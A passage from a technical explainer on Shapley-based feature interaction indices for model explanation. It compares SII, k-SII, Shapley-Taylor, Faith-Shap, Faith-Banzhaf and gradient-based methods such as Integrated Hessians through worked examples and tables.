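Only the triple's score, +2, shows the interaction. This score is, by the recursive axiom, the joint effect of a and b with the rule present minus their joint effect without it, or 1 − (−1). A pair score near zero is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst also computes higher-order scores or checks how much the discrete derivative varies between contexts.

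### Parts that are irrelevant to the prediction

Averaging over contexts also includes the model's behaviour on inputs quite unlike the one being explained. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that this makes single-part scores misleading. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

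In one of their examples, a classifier computes (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃), so x₁ determines whether the output copies x₂ or x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The only minimal set of feature values that guarantees this output is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so x₃ is irrelevant. They define v(S) as the average output over all possible values of the masked features, which still gives x₃ a Shapley value of 1/8.

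The problem carries over to pairs. The average output is 1/2 with everything masked, 1/2 with only x₁ known, 3/4 with only x₃ known and 1/2 with both known. The joint effect of x₁ and x₃ is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 3/4 + 1/2 = −1/4, and a similar calculation with x₂ known also gives −1/4. Both the SII and the BII of this pair are −1/4. The pair x₁ and x₂, which guarantees the prediction, gets the same score. Because the joint effect of x₁ and x₃ is the same in both contexts, any weighting of the contexts that sums to 1 would still give −1/4.

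Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables to find out how common such cases are. For 99.67% of these functions, at least one input gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero Shapley value. More serious errors are rarer. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and it ranks first in about 0.16%. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that misleading cases exist for any number of features above two or three, but the proof does not establish how often they occur in trained models.

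*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that attribution and relevance are different measures, because early advocates of Shapley explanations had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero. But "influence" can mean two things here. Changing x₃ alone cannot change this prediction, but x₃ does affect the output when x₁ is 0. The dummy axiom guarantees a zero only for a part that never changes v, and x₃ does change it.

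This reply is stronger for interactions than for single scores. The score of −1/4 for x₁ and x₃ reflects the fact that setting x₁ to 1 stops x₃ from affecting the output. That is useful to someone who wants to know how the inputs affect one another, but not to someone who wants a minimal reason for the prediction, because the score doesn't show that the pair is such a reason.

Interaction scores also help with the opposite error, in which a relevant feature scores zero, as gender did in the admissions example. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a model of two binary features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ guarantees the output, yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has one of 1/4. The pair's interaction is 1 − 1 − 5/4 + 3/4 = −1/2, so the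 zero for x₁ comes from the same kind of cancellation.

The critics propose keeping the Shapley value but replacing the value function. Létoffé et al. set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example with three features, the new v is a single AND term over x₁ and x₂. That pair gets an interaction score of 1, and every group containing x₃ gets zero by the dummy axiom.

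For groups, only half of the guarantee holds. The new value function still removes irrelevant parts from the scores, but a group that is a minimal explanation can score zero because its joint effects in different contexts cancel. Consider a classifier that outputs the majority of three binary features, with the input (1, 1, 1). Any two features are enough to guarantee the prediction, so every pair is a minimal explanation. Each pair has a joint effect of +1 when the third feature is masked and −1 when it is kept, because either member of the pair is then enough on its own. These effects average to zero, so the SII and BII of every pair are zero.

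The remedy has other drawbacks. The new v ignores how much the output changes when the prediction is not guaranteed, so it discards most of the information in a logit or a probability. Computing the new scores is also NP-hard for some classes of circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time. The software tool nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores and, for complex models, checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs.

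*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 data sets, scoring agreement between their rankings of the top five features from 0 to 1. Mean agreement ranged from 0.84 on the Iris flower data to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits, and it was below 0.55 on nine of the data sets. The paper concludes that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which describes the digit results much better than the Iris results. The comparison measures disagreement between two definitions of importance, each with its own estimation error, and has no independent standard for deciding which ranking is right.

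## Indices whose scores add up to the output

The SII and the BII score each group without regard to other groups' scores, so their scores cannot serve as shares of the output. Several later indices produce scores that add up to the output. These indices differ only in how they treat interactions above the chosen maximum order, which do not get their own scores, so they agree when a model has no such interactions.

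### Why the SII adds up to too much

Suppose a question-answering model reads four sentences, each stating one fact, and reaches its conclusion only if all four are present. The value function v is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other set, so v is a single AND term of weight 1. The analyst wants an explanation of order 2, which scores only the four individual facts and the six pairs.

The SII gives each fact its Shapley value of 1/4 and each pair 1/3. The four single scores already sum to 1, which equals v(N) − v(∅). The six pairs add another 2, for a total of 3. The BII gives each fact 1/8 and each pair 1/4, for a total of 2.

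Dividing every score by a constant does not solve the problem. For an AND of t parts, each pair has an SII of 1/(t − 1), so the pairs sum to t/2. This sum is 1 for a conclusion that needs two facts and 5 for one that needs ten, and one model may draw both kinds of conclusion. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) raises this objection and adds a more extreme case, the majority function, which outputs 1 when at least half of the parts are present. As parts are added, the total of the SII scores for all groups grows in size without limit and keeps changing sign, although the output to be shared is always 1.

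A statement such as "half of this output comes from interactions" is meaningful only if the scores add up to a fixed total. An analyst who only wants to rank pairs can ignore that total.

### One equation for two unknowns

A short calculation shows why the four Shapley axioms do not determine scores for pairs. Every value function is a weighted sum of AND terms, so by linearity it is enough to decide how to score one AND term over t parts. The dummy axiom gives zero to any group with a member outside those t parts. Symmetry gives every single part the same score a and every pair the same score b. Efficiency then requires

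$$t\,a+\frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,b=1.$$

Without pair scores, the only solution is a = 1/t, the Shapley value. With pair scores, each t gives one equation with two unknowns. In the four-fact game the equation is 4a + 6b = 1, and every solution satisfies the axioms.

Some of the solutions are odd. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe a "recursive Shapley" method, which computes the Shapley value of a Shapley value. In the four-fact game, it gives each fact 1/16 and each pair 1/8, which sum to 1. But for an AND of two parts, it gives each part 1/4 and the pair only 1/2, although neither part has any effect alone. We can exclude this by requiring that an AND term small enough to have its own score keep all of its weight. This requirement determines the scores for t = 2 but not for larger t.

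Dividing the equation by t gives a + (t − 1)b/2 = 1/t. The left side is a part's own score plus half the score of every pair it belongs to, and the right side is its Shapley value. By linearity, the same holds for every value function. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proves this for the three best-known efficient indices, k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. All three therefore split the same Shapley values and differ only in how they divide each value between the part itself and its pairs.

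Fumagalli and colleagues called the choice of a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question in 2023. The question has stayed open, and the software that Thies and colleagues released in 2026 can compute up to ten indices.

### k-SII

The most direct repair keeps the SII for groups of the maximum order k and adjusts the scores of smaller groups until the total is right. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, call the results n-Shapley values. The other common name, k-SII, avoids confusion with the number of parts n. They define the scores recursively, which amounts to

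$$\text{k-SII}(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S,\;|T|\le k}B_{|T|-|S|}\,\mathrm{SII}(T),$$

where B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. At order 2, each pair keeps its SII, and each part gets its Shapley value minus half the SII of every pair it belongs to. Scott Lundberg and others had already used this version for pairs.

The SII gives a group 1/(j + 1) of every AND term that contains the group and j further parts. The Bernoulli numbers reverse this division. If the sum above includes sets T of every size, the reversal is exact and the sum returns the Möbius coefficients. With a smaller k, the sum omits the larger sets, so the reversal is incomplete. The scores equal the Shapley value at k = 1 and the Möbius coefficients at k = n, and they sum to v(N) − v(∅) for every k.

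In the four-fact game, each of the six pairs keeps its score of 1/3, and each of the four facts gets 1/4 − ½ × 3 × 1/3 = −1/4. The scores add up to 6/3 − 4/4 = 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this kind of correction. In their example, a model outputs x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each input adds 1 by itself, yet subtracting half the pair scores from its Shapley value leaves 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own formula gives 1 − c/6.) The total correction also grows with the number of interacting parts. For an AND of t parts, each part's single score is 1/t − 1/2. If a conclusion needs ten facts, each fact scores −0.4, so the single scores sum to −4 and the pair scores must sum to 5 to give the output of 1.

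The lower-order scores also lack their own justification. The recursive axiom supports the top-order SII scores but does not hold for the adjusted scores below them.

### Generalized additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg give k-SII a different kind of support, by connecting it to a class of models that people can read directly. A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few inputs:

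$$f(x)=\sum_{|S|\le k}f_S(x_S).$$

If k is 1, a reader can plot each input's function as a curve and see the whole model. With interactions, the same model can be decomposed in many ways, because one can add a function of x₁ to the term for x₁ alone and subtract it from the term for a pair that includes x₁. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each value function v corresponds to exactly one decomposition of f, as long as v(S) depends only on the inputs in S. The component functions of that decomposition are the Möbius coefficients.

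They then prove that if the model is a GAM of order k, the k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of order k all equal its component functions. The theorem requires either independent inputs or a v(S) that averages over the missing inputs without using their correlation with the known ones. Otherwise, a model that reads only one input can appear to have an interaction. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁, with both averaging zero. If v(S) is the expected output given the known inputs, knowing either input reveals the output, so both inputs get a coefficient of x₁ and the pair gets −x₁.

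Bordt and von Luxburg tested the theorem on widely used software by training a GAM without interactions on US census data and running Kernel SHAP on it. The Shapley values for one input lay almost exactly on that input's curve in the model. For models with interactions, the plotted values scatter, because an input's Shapley value also includes its share of interactions with other inputs. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the scatter for age disappeared as they raised the maximum interaction order k to the number of inputs.

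The same decomposition gives a measure of how much interaction a model contains: the average order of its terms, weighted by their size. Across four data sets, this amount varied widely between types of classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a great deal of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. Its predictions are also easy to explain by showing the few stored examples that determined them. A long list of interactions can therefore mean that the model follows a simple procedure that is hard to describe as a sum of terms.

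High-order scores are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg computed scores up to order 10 for checkerboard functions whose only true effect was a single interaction. When they used too few samples to estimate v, false lower-order effects appeared. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one, even with up to a million samples.

### Shapley-Taylor

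Dhamdhere and colleagues object to leakage into lower orders and add the interaction distribution axiom to prevent it. If v is an AND over a set T, the axiom requires every smaller group inside T with fewer than k members to score zero. In the four-fact game with k = 2, this sets a to 0, and efficiency then gives b = 1/6.

The general proof takes the same steps. An AND term of order k or less keeps its whole weight. For a larger one, over t parts, the new axiom leaves only its subgroups of order k, and by symmetry and efficiency they share the weight equally. The scores are

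$$\mathrm{ST}(S)=\begin{cases}m(S)&|S|<k\\[4pt]\dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\dfrac{\Delta_Sv(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}&|S|=k.\end{cases}$$

The top line is the Möbius coefficient. The bottom line is the group's average discrete derivative when the parts are added one at a time in random order, with the derivative measured in the context of the parts that came before all of the group's members. In the four-fact game, this derivative is 1 only for the last two facts added. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to come last, so each scores 1/6.

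The name comes from the Taylor series. Suppose the analyst keeps each part independently with probability p, and let g(p) be the expected output. Then g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N), and for k = 2 Taylor's theorem gives

$$g(1)=g(0)+g'(0)+\int_0^1(1-p)\,g''(p)\,dp.$$

The first derivative g′(0) is the sum of the single-part Möbius coefficients, and the integral, which is the remainder of the series, is the sum of the pair scores. In the four-fact game, g(p) = p⁴, so g′(0) is 0 and the integral of (1 − p) × 12p² is 1, which means the pair scores add up to the whole output.

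The majority vote of three parts, in which every pair has an SII of zero, shows the axiom's effect. At order 2, k-SII and Faith-Shap both give each part 1/3 and each pair 0, while Shapley-Taylor gives each part 0 and each pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the Shapley-Taylor scores more reasonable because no part can produce a majority alone.

Tsai and colleagues argue that the axiom favours the top order too much and makes the scores a poor description of the model. In their example, up to 11 people work as a team. One person alone earns nothing. A team of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 per pair because any two people may fail to cooperate. A sensible summary would give each person about 1 and each pair about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone earns 0. The full team's output of 5.5 is then divided among the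 55 pairs, which get +0.1 each. That sign is wrong for anyone who wants to know whether pairs help or hurt. If the penalty is 0.2 per pair, the full team earns 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although teams of two to ten people all earn something.

Tsai and colleagues built this game to be irregular for teams of one, which are exactly the teams Shapley-Taylor uses to score individuals. Zero is also the correct answer if the question is what a person earns alone, and 0.95 would be badly wrong. But Shapley-Taylor relies on nearly empty contexts in other games too. For two words in a 100-word review, the pair score gives 99 times as much weight to the context with none of the other words as to the context with all of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider pushing large interactions to the top order an advantage or a drawback depending on the goal.

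### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues prefer to extend the regression behind Kernel SHAP. Faith-Shap keeps its weighting π(S) and adds terms for groups up to order k:

$$\min_{e}\sum_{S\subseteq N}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le k}e_T\Bigr)^2.$$

As in Kernel SHAP, the infinite weights make the fit exact at the empty and full sets, which gives efficiency.

For the four-fact game the minimum is easy to find by hand. Efficiency gives b = (1 − 4a)/6, so the fitted function predicts a for one fact, 1/6 + 4a/3 for two and 1/2 + a for three. The true output is 0 in all three cases. With four facts, the sets of size one, two and three have total weights of 1, 3/4 and 1, and the error to minimise is

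$$a^2+\tfrac34\left(\tfrac16+\tfrac{4a}{3}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12+a\right)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = −1/5 and therefore b = 3/10. In general, with s = |S| and t = |T|, the scores are

$$\mathrm{FS}(S)=m(S)+(-1)^{k-s}\sum_{T\supset S,\;t>k}\frac{(k+s-1)!\,(t-1)!\,(t-s-1)!}{(s-1)!\,(k-s)!\,(t-k-1)!\,(t+k-1)!}\,m(T).$$

The extra premise here is faithfulness, which requires the scores to be the coefficients of some weighted regression of this form, with finite weights everywhere except possibly at the two ends. Tsai and colleagues prove that only Faith-Shap meets this requirement together with linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. They regard faithfulness as more natural than the recursive and interaction distribution axioms, because people already value Shapley explanations for approximating the model. The choice is still substantive, because k-SII and Shapley-Taylor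 satisfy the same four axioms and only the regression requirement excludes them. The weights also follow from the axioms and were not chosen to match the maskings on which a user would want accurate predictions.

Faith-Shap's lower-order scores are also hard to interpret in practice, except as coefficients in a fit. Its top-order scores are weighted averages of discrete derivatives, like those of the SII, but Fumagalli and colleagues note that no simple formula of this kind is known for the lower orders.

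### Faith-Banzhaf

If the regression gives all 2ⁿ sets equal weight, the result is the Faith-Banzhaf index:

$$\mathrm{FB}(S)=m(S)+(-1)^{k-s}\sum_{T\supset S,\;t>k}\frac{1}{2^{\,t-s}}\binom{t-s-1}{k-s}\,m(T).$$

Tsai and colleagues show that it is the only regression index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and a group version of 2-efficiency, the axiom about merging two parts into one. Its top-order scores equal the BII. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman studied the same approximation in 1992, before it had this name.

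Because parity functions are orthogonal, the best approximation of order k under equal weights is the Fourier expansion with all terms above order k removed, rewritten as AND terms. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of the removed terms. In the four-fact game, the fit omits four coefficients of order 3 and one of order 4, each of size 1/16, so the mean squared error is 5/256.

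The fit assigns each fact −1/4, each pair 1/4 and the empty set a constant of 3/16. It need not match v on the fully masked input or the full one. Here it predicts 3/16 for the fully masked input, where the true output is 0, and 3/16 − 1 + 3/2 = 11/16 for the full input, where the true output is 1. The error on the full input grows for larger conjunctions. If the conclusion needs ten facts, they are all present in only one of 1,024 maskings, and the fit predicts about 0.05 for the full input, even though that input's output is the one the analyst wanted to explain.

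### The four-fact game compared

| Index | Constant | Each fact | Each pair | Sum without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | none | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| BII | none | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| k-SII | 0 | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 3/16 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The pair scores differ because the indices weight contexts differently. If each of the other parts is present with probability p, the expected joint effect of two facts is p², since the effect occurs only when both of the other facts are present. Tsai and colleagues give formulas that express every pair score in the table as an average of this quantity over p. The SII and k-SII weight all values of p equally, which gives 1/3. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − p), which is larger for contexts with few parts present, and gives 1/6. Faith-Shap uses 6p(1 −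 p), which is largest when about half the parts are present, and gives 3/10. The BII and Faith-Banzhaf use only p = 1/2, which gives 1/4.

Each index's prediction for a set is the constant plus the scores of all groups within that set. The last column gives R², with all 16 maskings weighted equally.

| Facts present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
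| k-SII | 0 | −1/4 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −0.24 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 3/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 | 3/16 | 11/16 | 0.67 |

Faith-Banzhaf is the fit that maximises this measure, so it must come first. Shapley-Taylor's negative R² means that always predicting the average output would do better. Under the weighting that Faith-Shap uses to minimise error, its error is 0.138, compared with 0.146 for k-SII and 0.271 for Shapley-Taylor. Its advantage over k-SII is small here, although the two indices start from quite different premises.

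### Negative scores for facts that never hurt

Adding a fact never lowers the output in this game, yet three of the indices give each fact a negative score. An editor who saw a score of −1/5 might delete that fact's sentence to strengthen the conclusion, but this would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The negative score compensates for the pair scores. Under Faith-Shap the six pairs sum to 9/5, so the scores of the four facts must bring the total down to 1. As facts are added, the true output stays at 0 until the last one, when it jumps to 1. A function with only single and pair terms cannot bend that sharply, so it dips below zero at first, which keeps it from rising too far before the last fact is added. The least-squares fit to an AND of three parts gave each part a misleading −0.25 for the same reason, since that fit was a Faith-Banzhaf explanation of order 2.

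The relation to the Shapley value helps explain such scores. Under Faith-Shap, a fact's own score of −1/5 plus half of each of its three pair scores of 3/10 is 1/4, a sensible share of the credit. Adding up all the terms that contain a fact estimates the loss from deleting it. This gives −1/5 + 9/10 = 7/10 under Faith-Shap and 3/4 under k-SII. Both are closer to the true loss of 1 than the 1/2 from Shapley-Taylor, which has no negative scores.

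But some negative scores are a part's true separate effect. In the "never fails" game, all three efficient indices correctly give each word a score of −1, because the game has no interactions above order 2. We can't distinguish this case from the four-fact game by the sign of a single score, but we can by running the model on each part alone, which takes n + 1 runs including the fully masked input. If v({i}) − v(∅) is zero and the score is negative, the minus sign comes from interactions.

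### Changing the maximum order

Unlike its SII and BII, a group's scores under the other four indices depend on the maximum order, and in the four-fact game some of these scores change sign when the maximum order changes.

| Index | Each fact at orders 1, 2, 3, 4 | Each pair at orders 2, 3, 4 | Each triple at orders 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1/4, −1/4, 0, 0 | 1/3, −1/6, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | 1/6, 0, 0 | 1/4, 0 |
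| Faith-Shap | 1/4, −1/5, 1/20, 0 | 3/10, −1/5, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/8, −1/4, 1/8, 0 | 1/4, −1/4, 0 | 1/2, 0 |

At order 4, all four indices give the full set a score of 1 and everything else 0, which is the true description. Every index except Shapley-Taylor makes a pair appear synergistic at order 2 but redundant at order 3. A pair has no effect without the other two facts, so neither score describes what the pair does by itself.

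Tsai and colleagues consider it an advantage that scores change with the maximum order, since an explanation limited to pairs should make the best use of pairs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which applies Shapley interactions to causal models, also presents explanations of increasing order, from Shapley values to Möbius coefficients, as increasingly fine views of the same structure. In the four-fact game, the intermediate views are finer only when all their scores are read together. A score read alone can become more misleading as the order rises, as the scores for single facts do between orders 1 and 2. Shapley-Taylor scores are the most stable, because a group's score stops changing once the maximum order exceeds the group's size.

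An analyst should therefore state the maximum order k with the scores and compare two explanations only if they share it. Recomputing the scores at order k + 1 is a useful check, because they stay the same if the model has no interactions above order k.

### Which index for which purpose

All six indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. The table lists the properties on which they differ. "Regression" means that one weighted fit produces all the scores.

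| Index | Efficiency | Recursive | Group 2-efficiency | Interaction distribution | Regression | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | no | yes | no | no | no | Comparing groups of one size when no total is needed |
| BII | no | yes | yes | no | no | The same, for inputs with about half their parts masked |
| k-SII | yes | no | no | no | no | Splitting Shapley values while keeping the SII at the top order |
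| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | no | yes | no | Showing what small groups do by themselves |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes | Approximating the model while matching the explained output exactly |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | yes | no | yes | Predicting outputs on random maskings as accurately as possible |

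## Interactions from gradients and from other attribution methods

The six indices above use only the model's outputs on masked inputs, where each part is either fully present or fully absent. With access to a network's weights, an analyst can also compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input value. Gradient methods can give unequal shares to parts that all masking-based indices treat alike. Another approach starts from any attribution method and measures how one part's score changes when other parts are masked.

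### Integrated gradients and Integrated Hessians

The gradient at the input itself can be close to zero even for a decisive part, because a network that is already certain of its answer barely responds to small changes. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

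$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that φᵢ is itself a function of the input, so integrated gradients can explain it too. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to φᵢ to find how much of part i's score is due to part j. For two different parts, this gives

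$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,f_{ij}\bigl(x'+st\,(x-x')\bigr)\,ds\,dt,$$

where fᵢⱼ is the second derivative of f with respect to parts i and j. It measures how the slope for part i changes as part j changes, and the Hessian is the table of all such derivatives. The score Γᵢᵢ, which Janizek and colleagues call the main effect of part i, also contains a first-derivative term. Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ are equal, so the pair's total score is 2Γᵢⱼ. All the scores together sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice a sum over sample points replaces the double integral, and about 50 points are often enough, though large models can need up to 300.

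Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes the XOR of two binary inputs. With both inputs off as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each input a score of zero whether both are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians separates the two cases. When both inputs are on, it gives each a main effect of 5.48 and sets Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ to −5.48 each. These values follow the same pattern as the AND expansion of XOR, whose coefficients are 1, 1 and −2. The plain Hessian at the input would miss the interaction because the output is flat there.

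### Networks without second derivatives

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, x). Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the boundaries between linear pieces, where they do not exist. Inputs can still interact, but the interactions come from these boundaries. For example, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either input is set to 0. This is the same AND as in game A, but the formula for Γ₁₂ gives zero.

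Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network, without retraining it, with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^{βx})/β, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. A smaller β reduces the number of sample points needed but makes the smoothed network differ more from the original. In the AND example, the pair's total score approaches 0.35 as β grows, and each input's main effect approaches 0.33. The scores now sum to 1, but about two thirds of the total goes to the main effects, even though neither input has an effect alone.

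Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object that SoftPlus smooths every neuron separately, which gives little control over how the whole function is smoothed. They smooth the output instead, by averaging it over random Gaussian changes δ to the input, and take the Hessian of that average. Averaging the network's own Hessians would not work, since they are almost all zero. But an extension of a result called Stein's lemma gives the smoothed Hessian from gradients alone:

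$$\nabla^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\delta)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Sigma^{-1}\delta\,\nabla f(x+\delta)^{\top}\bigr],$$

where Σ is the covariance of the noise. If the slope for part i tends to be higher when the noise raises part j, the two parts have a positive interaction.

Torop and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network trained to memorise a function whose second derivative is 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. At the centre, SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of the four values, at all but the smallest noise levels. The SoftPlus version reached 2.5 only within a narrow range of β. However, SmoothHess has no baseline and describes only a neighbourhood of the input. In the AND example, the boundary is about 0.7 from the point (1, 1), so much smaller noise would not reveal the interaction.

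### How the joint term leaks into single scores

A small polynomial shows why Integrated Hessians assigned so much of the AND to single inputs. Let f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero, and write I for the joint term x₁x₂². The output is x₁ when x₂ is masked and 0 when x₁ is masked, so the Möbius coefficients are x₁ for the first input, 0 for the second and I for the pair.

Integrated gradients divides I between the inputs:

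$$\phi_1=x_1\int_0^1(1+\alpha^2x_2^2)\,d\alpha=x_1+\tfrac13 I,\qquad \phi_2=x_2\int_0^1 2\alpha^2x_1x_2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23 I.$$

The second round divides these scores in the same proportions. Of the I/3 in φ₁, one third stays with x₁ and two thirds go to x₂, so Γ₁₁ = x₁ + I/9 and Γ₁₂ = 2I/9. Of the 2I/3 in φ₂, one third goes to x₁ and two thirds stay with x₂, so Γ₂₁ = 2I/9 and Γ₂₂ = 4I/9. The pair gets only 4/9 of the joint term, while 1/9 goes to x₁ alone and 4/9 to x₂ alone.

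At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output is 10. Integrated Hessians attributes 2 to x₁, 4 to x₂ and 4 to the pair, but the true effects are 1, 0 and 9. The 4 attributed to x₂ (Γ₂₂) is therefore not a main effect in the usual sense, since x₂ has no effect without x₁.

The leak occurs in any serial method, meaning one that applies an attribution method to its own output. The second round starts from a baseline where both inputs are absent, so it credits x₁ with part of the I/3 in x₁'s own score. The recursive Shapley method is also serial and leaks for the same reason.

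### Why monomials determine a gradient method

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that how a method treats monomials (products of powers, such as x₁x₂²) determines how it treats all analytic functions, which are functions that equal their Taylor series. Networks with sigmoid or swish activations are analytic, but ReLU networks are not.

The theorem requires the method to be linear and its scores for successive Taylor approximations of f to converge to its scores for f. Each approximation is a weighted sum of monomials, so linearity gives its scores from those of the monomials, and convergence then gives the scores for f. Two methods that meet these conditions and give every monomial the same scores therefore agree on every analytic function.

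With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each input a share of the monomial equal to its exponent divided by the sum of all exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101, whereas the Shapley value gives each a half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split intuitively wrong. But it is reasonable for measuring the effect of removing an input, since removing either one reduces the output to zero. The exponents matter only if the inputs can take intermediate values, as the brightness of a pixel can. A word is either present or absent. In a language model, integrated gradients follows a path from the baseline's vector to the word's vector, and most points on that path don't correspond to any word.

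Integrated Hessians assigns a single input the square of its integrated-gradients share, and a pair twice the product of the two inputs' shares. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, it therefore attributes about 98% of the output to x₁ alone and only about 2% to the pair, although x₁ has no effect without x₂.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two repairs. One of them, Augmented Integrated Hessians, first assigns each group up to the maximum order k its own synergy function, the continuous version of its Möbius coefficient, then applies the original method to what remains. This stops pair terms from contributing to single scores, but with k = 2 a term in three inputs still does.

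Their other method, Sum of Powers, also assigns each term of order k or less to the group of inputs it contains. It divides a larger monomial only among groups of exactly k inputs, in proportion to the sum of each group's exponents. Shapley-Taylor also divides larger terms only among groups of k inputs, but it does so equally. For the monomial x₁x₂²x₃ and k = 2, the shares are as follows.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ and x₃ |
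|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, original or augmented | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For the two-input polynomial, Sum of Powers gives x₁, 0 and I, with no leakage. These are the Möbius coefficients, which an analyst could get from four masked runs without gradients. The gradients change the result only for terms above the maximum order. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best. They suggest a method like Sum of Powers for finding strong interactions of a particular size, and an iterated one like Integrated Hessians for showing interactions of all sizes up to k.

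### Meta-attributions

Baniecki and colleagues avoid the leak by keeping part i in place while they explain its score. Their method works with any attribution method φ that can be run on masked inputs. Let φᵢ(T) be the score of part i when only the parts in T are kept. For each i, they define a game whose players are the other parts and whose value function is

$$\nu_i(S)=\phi_i(S\cup\{i\}).$$

The meta-attribution from j to i is the Shapley value of j in this game:

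$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr].$$

The effect of j on i is the average change in i's score when j is added. The individual effect φᵢ→ᵢ is i's score when every other part is masked.

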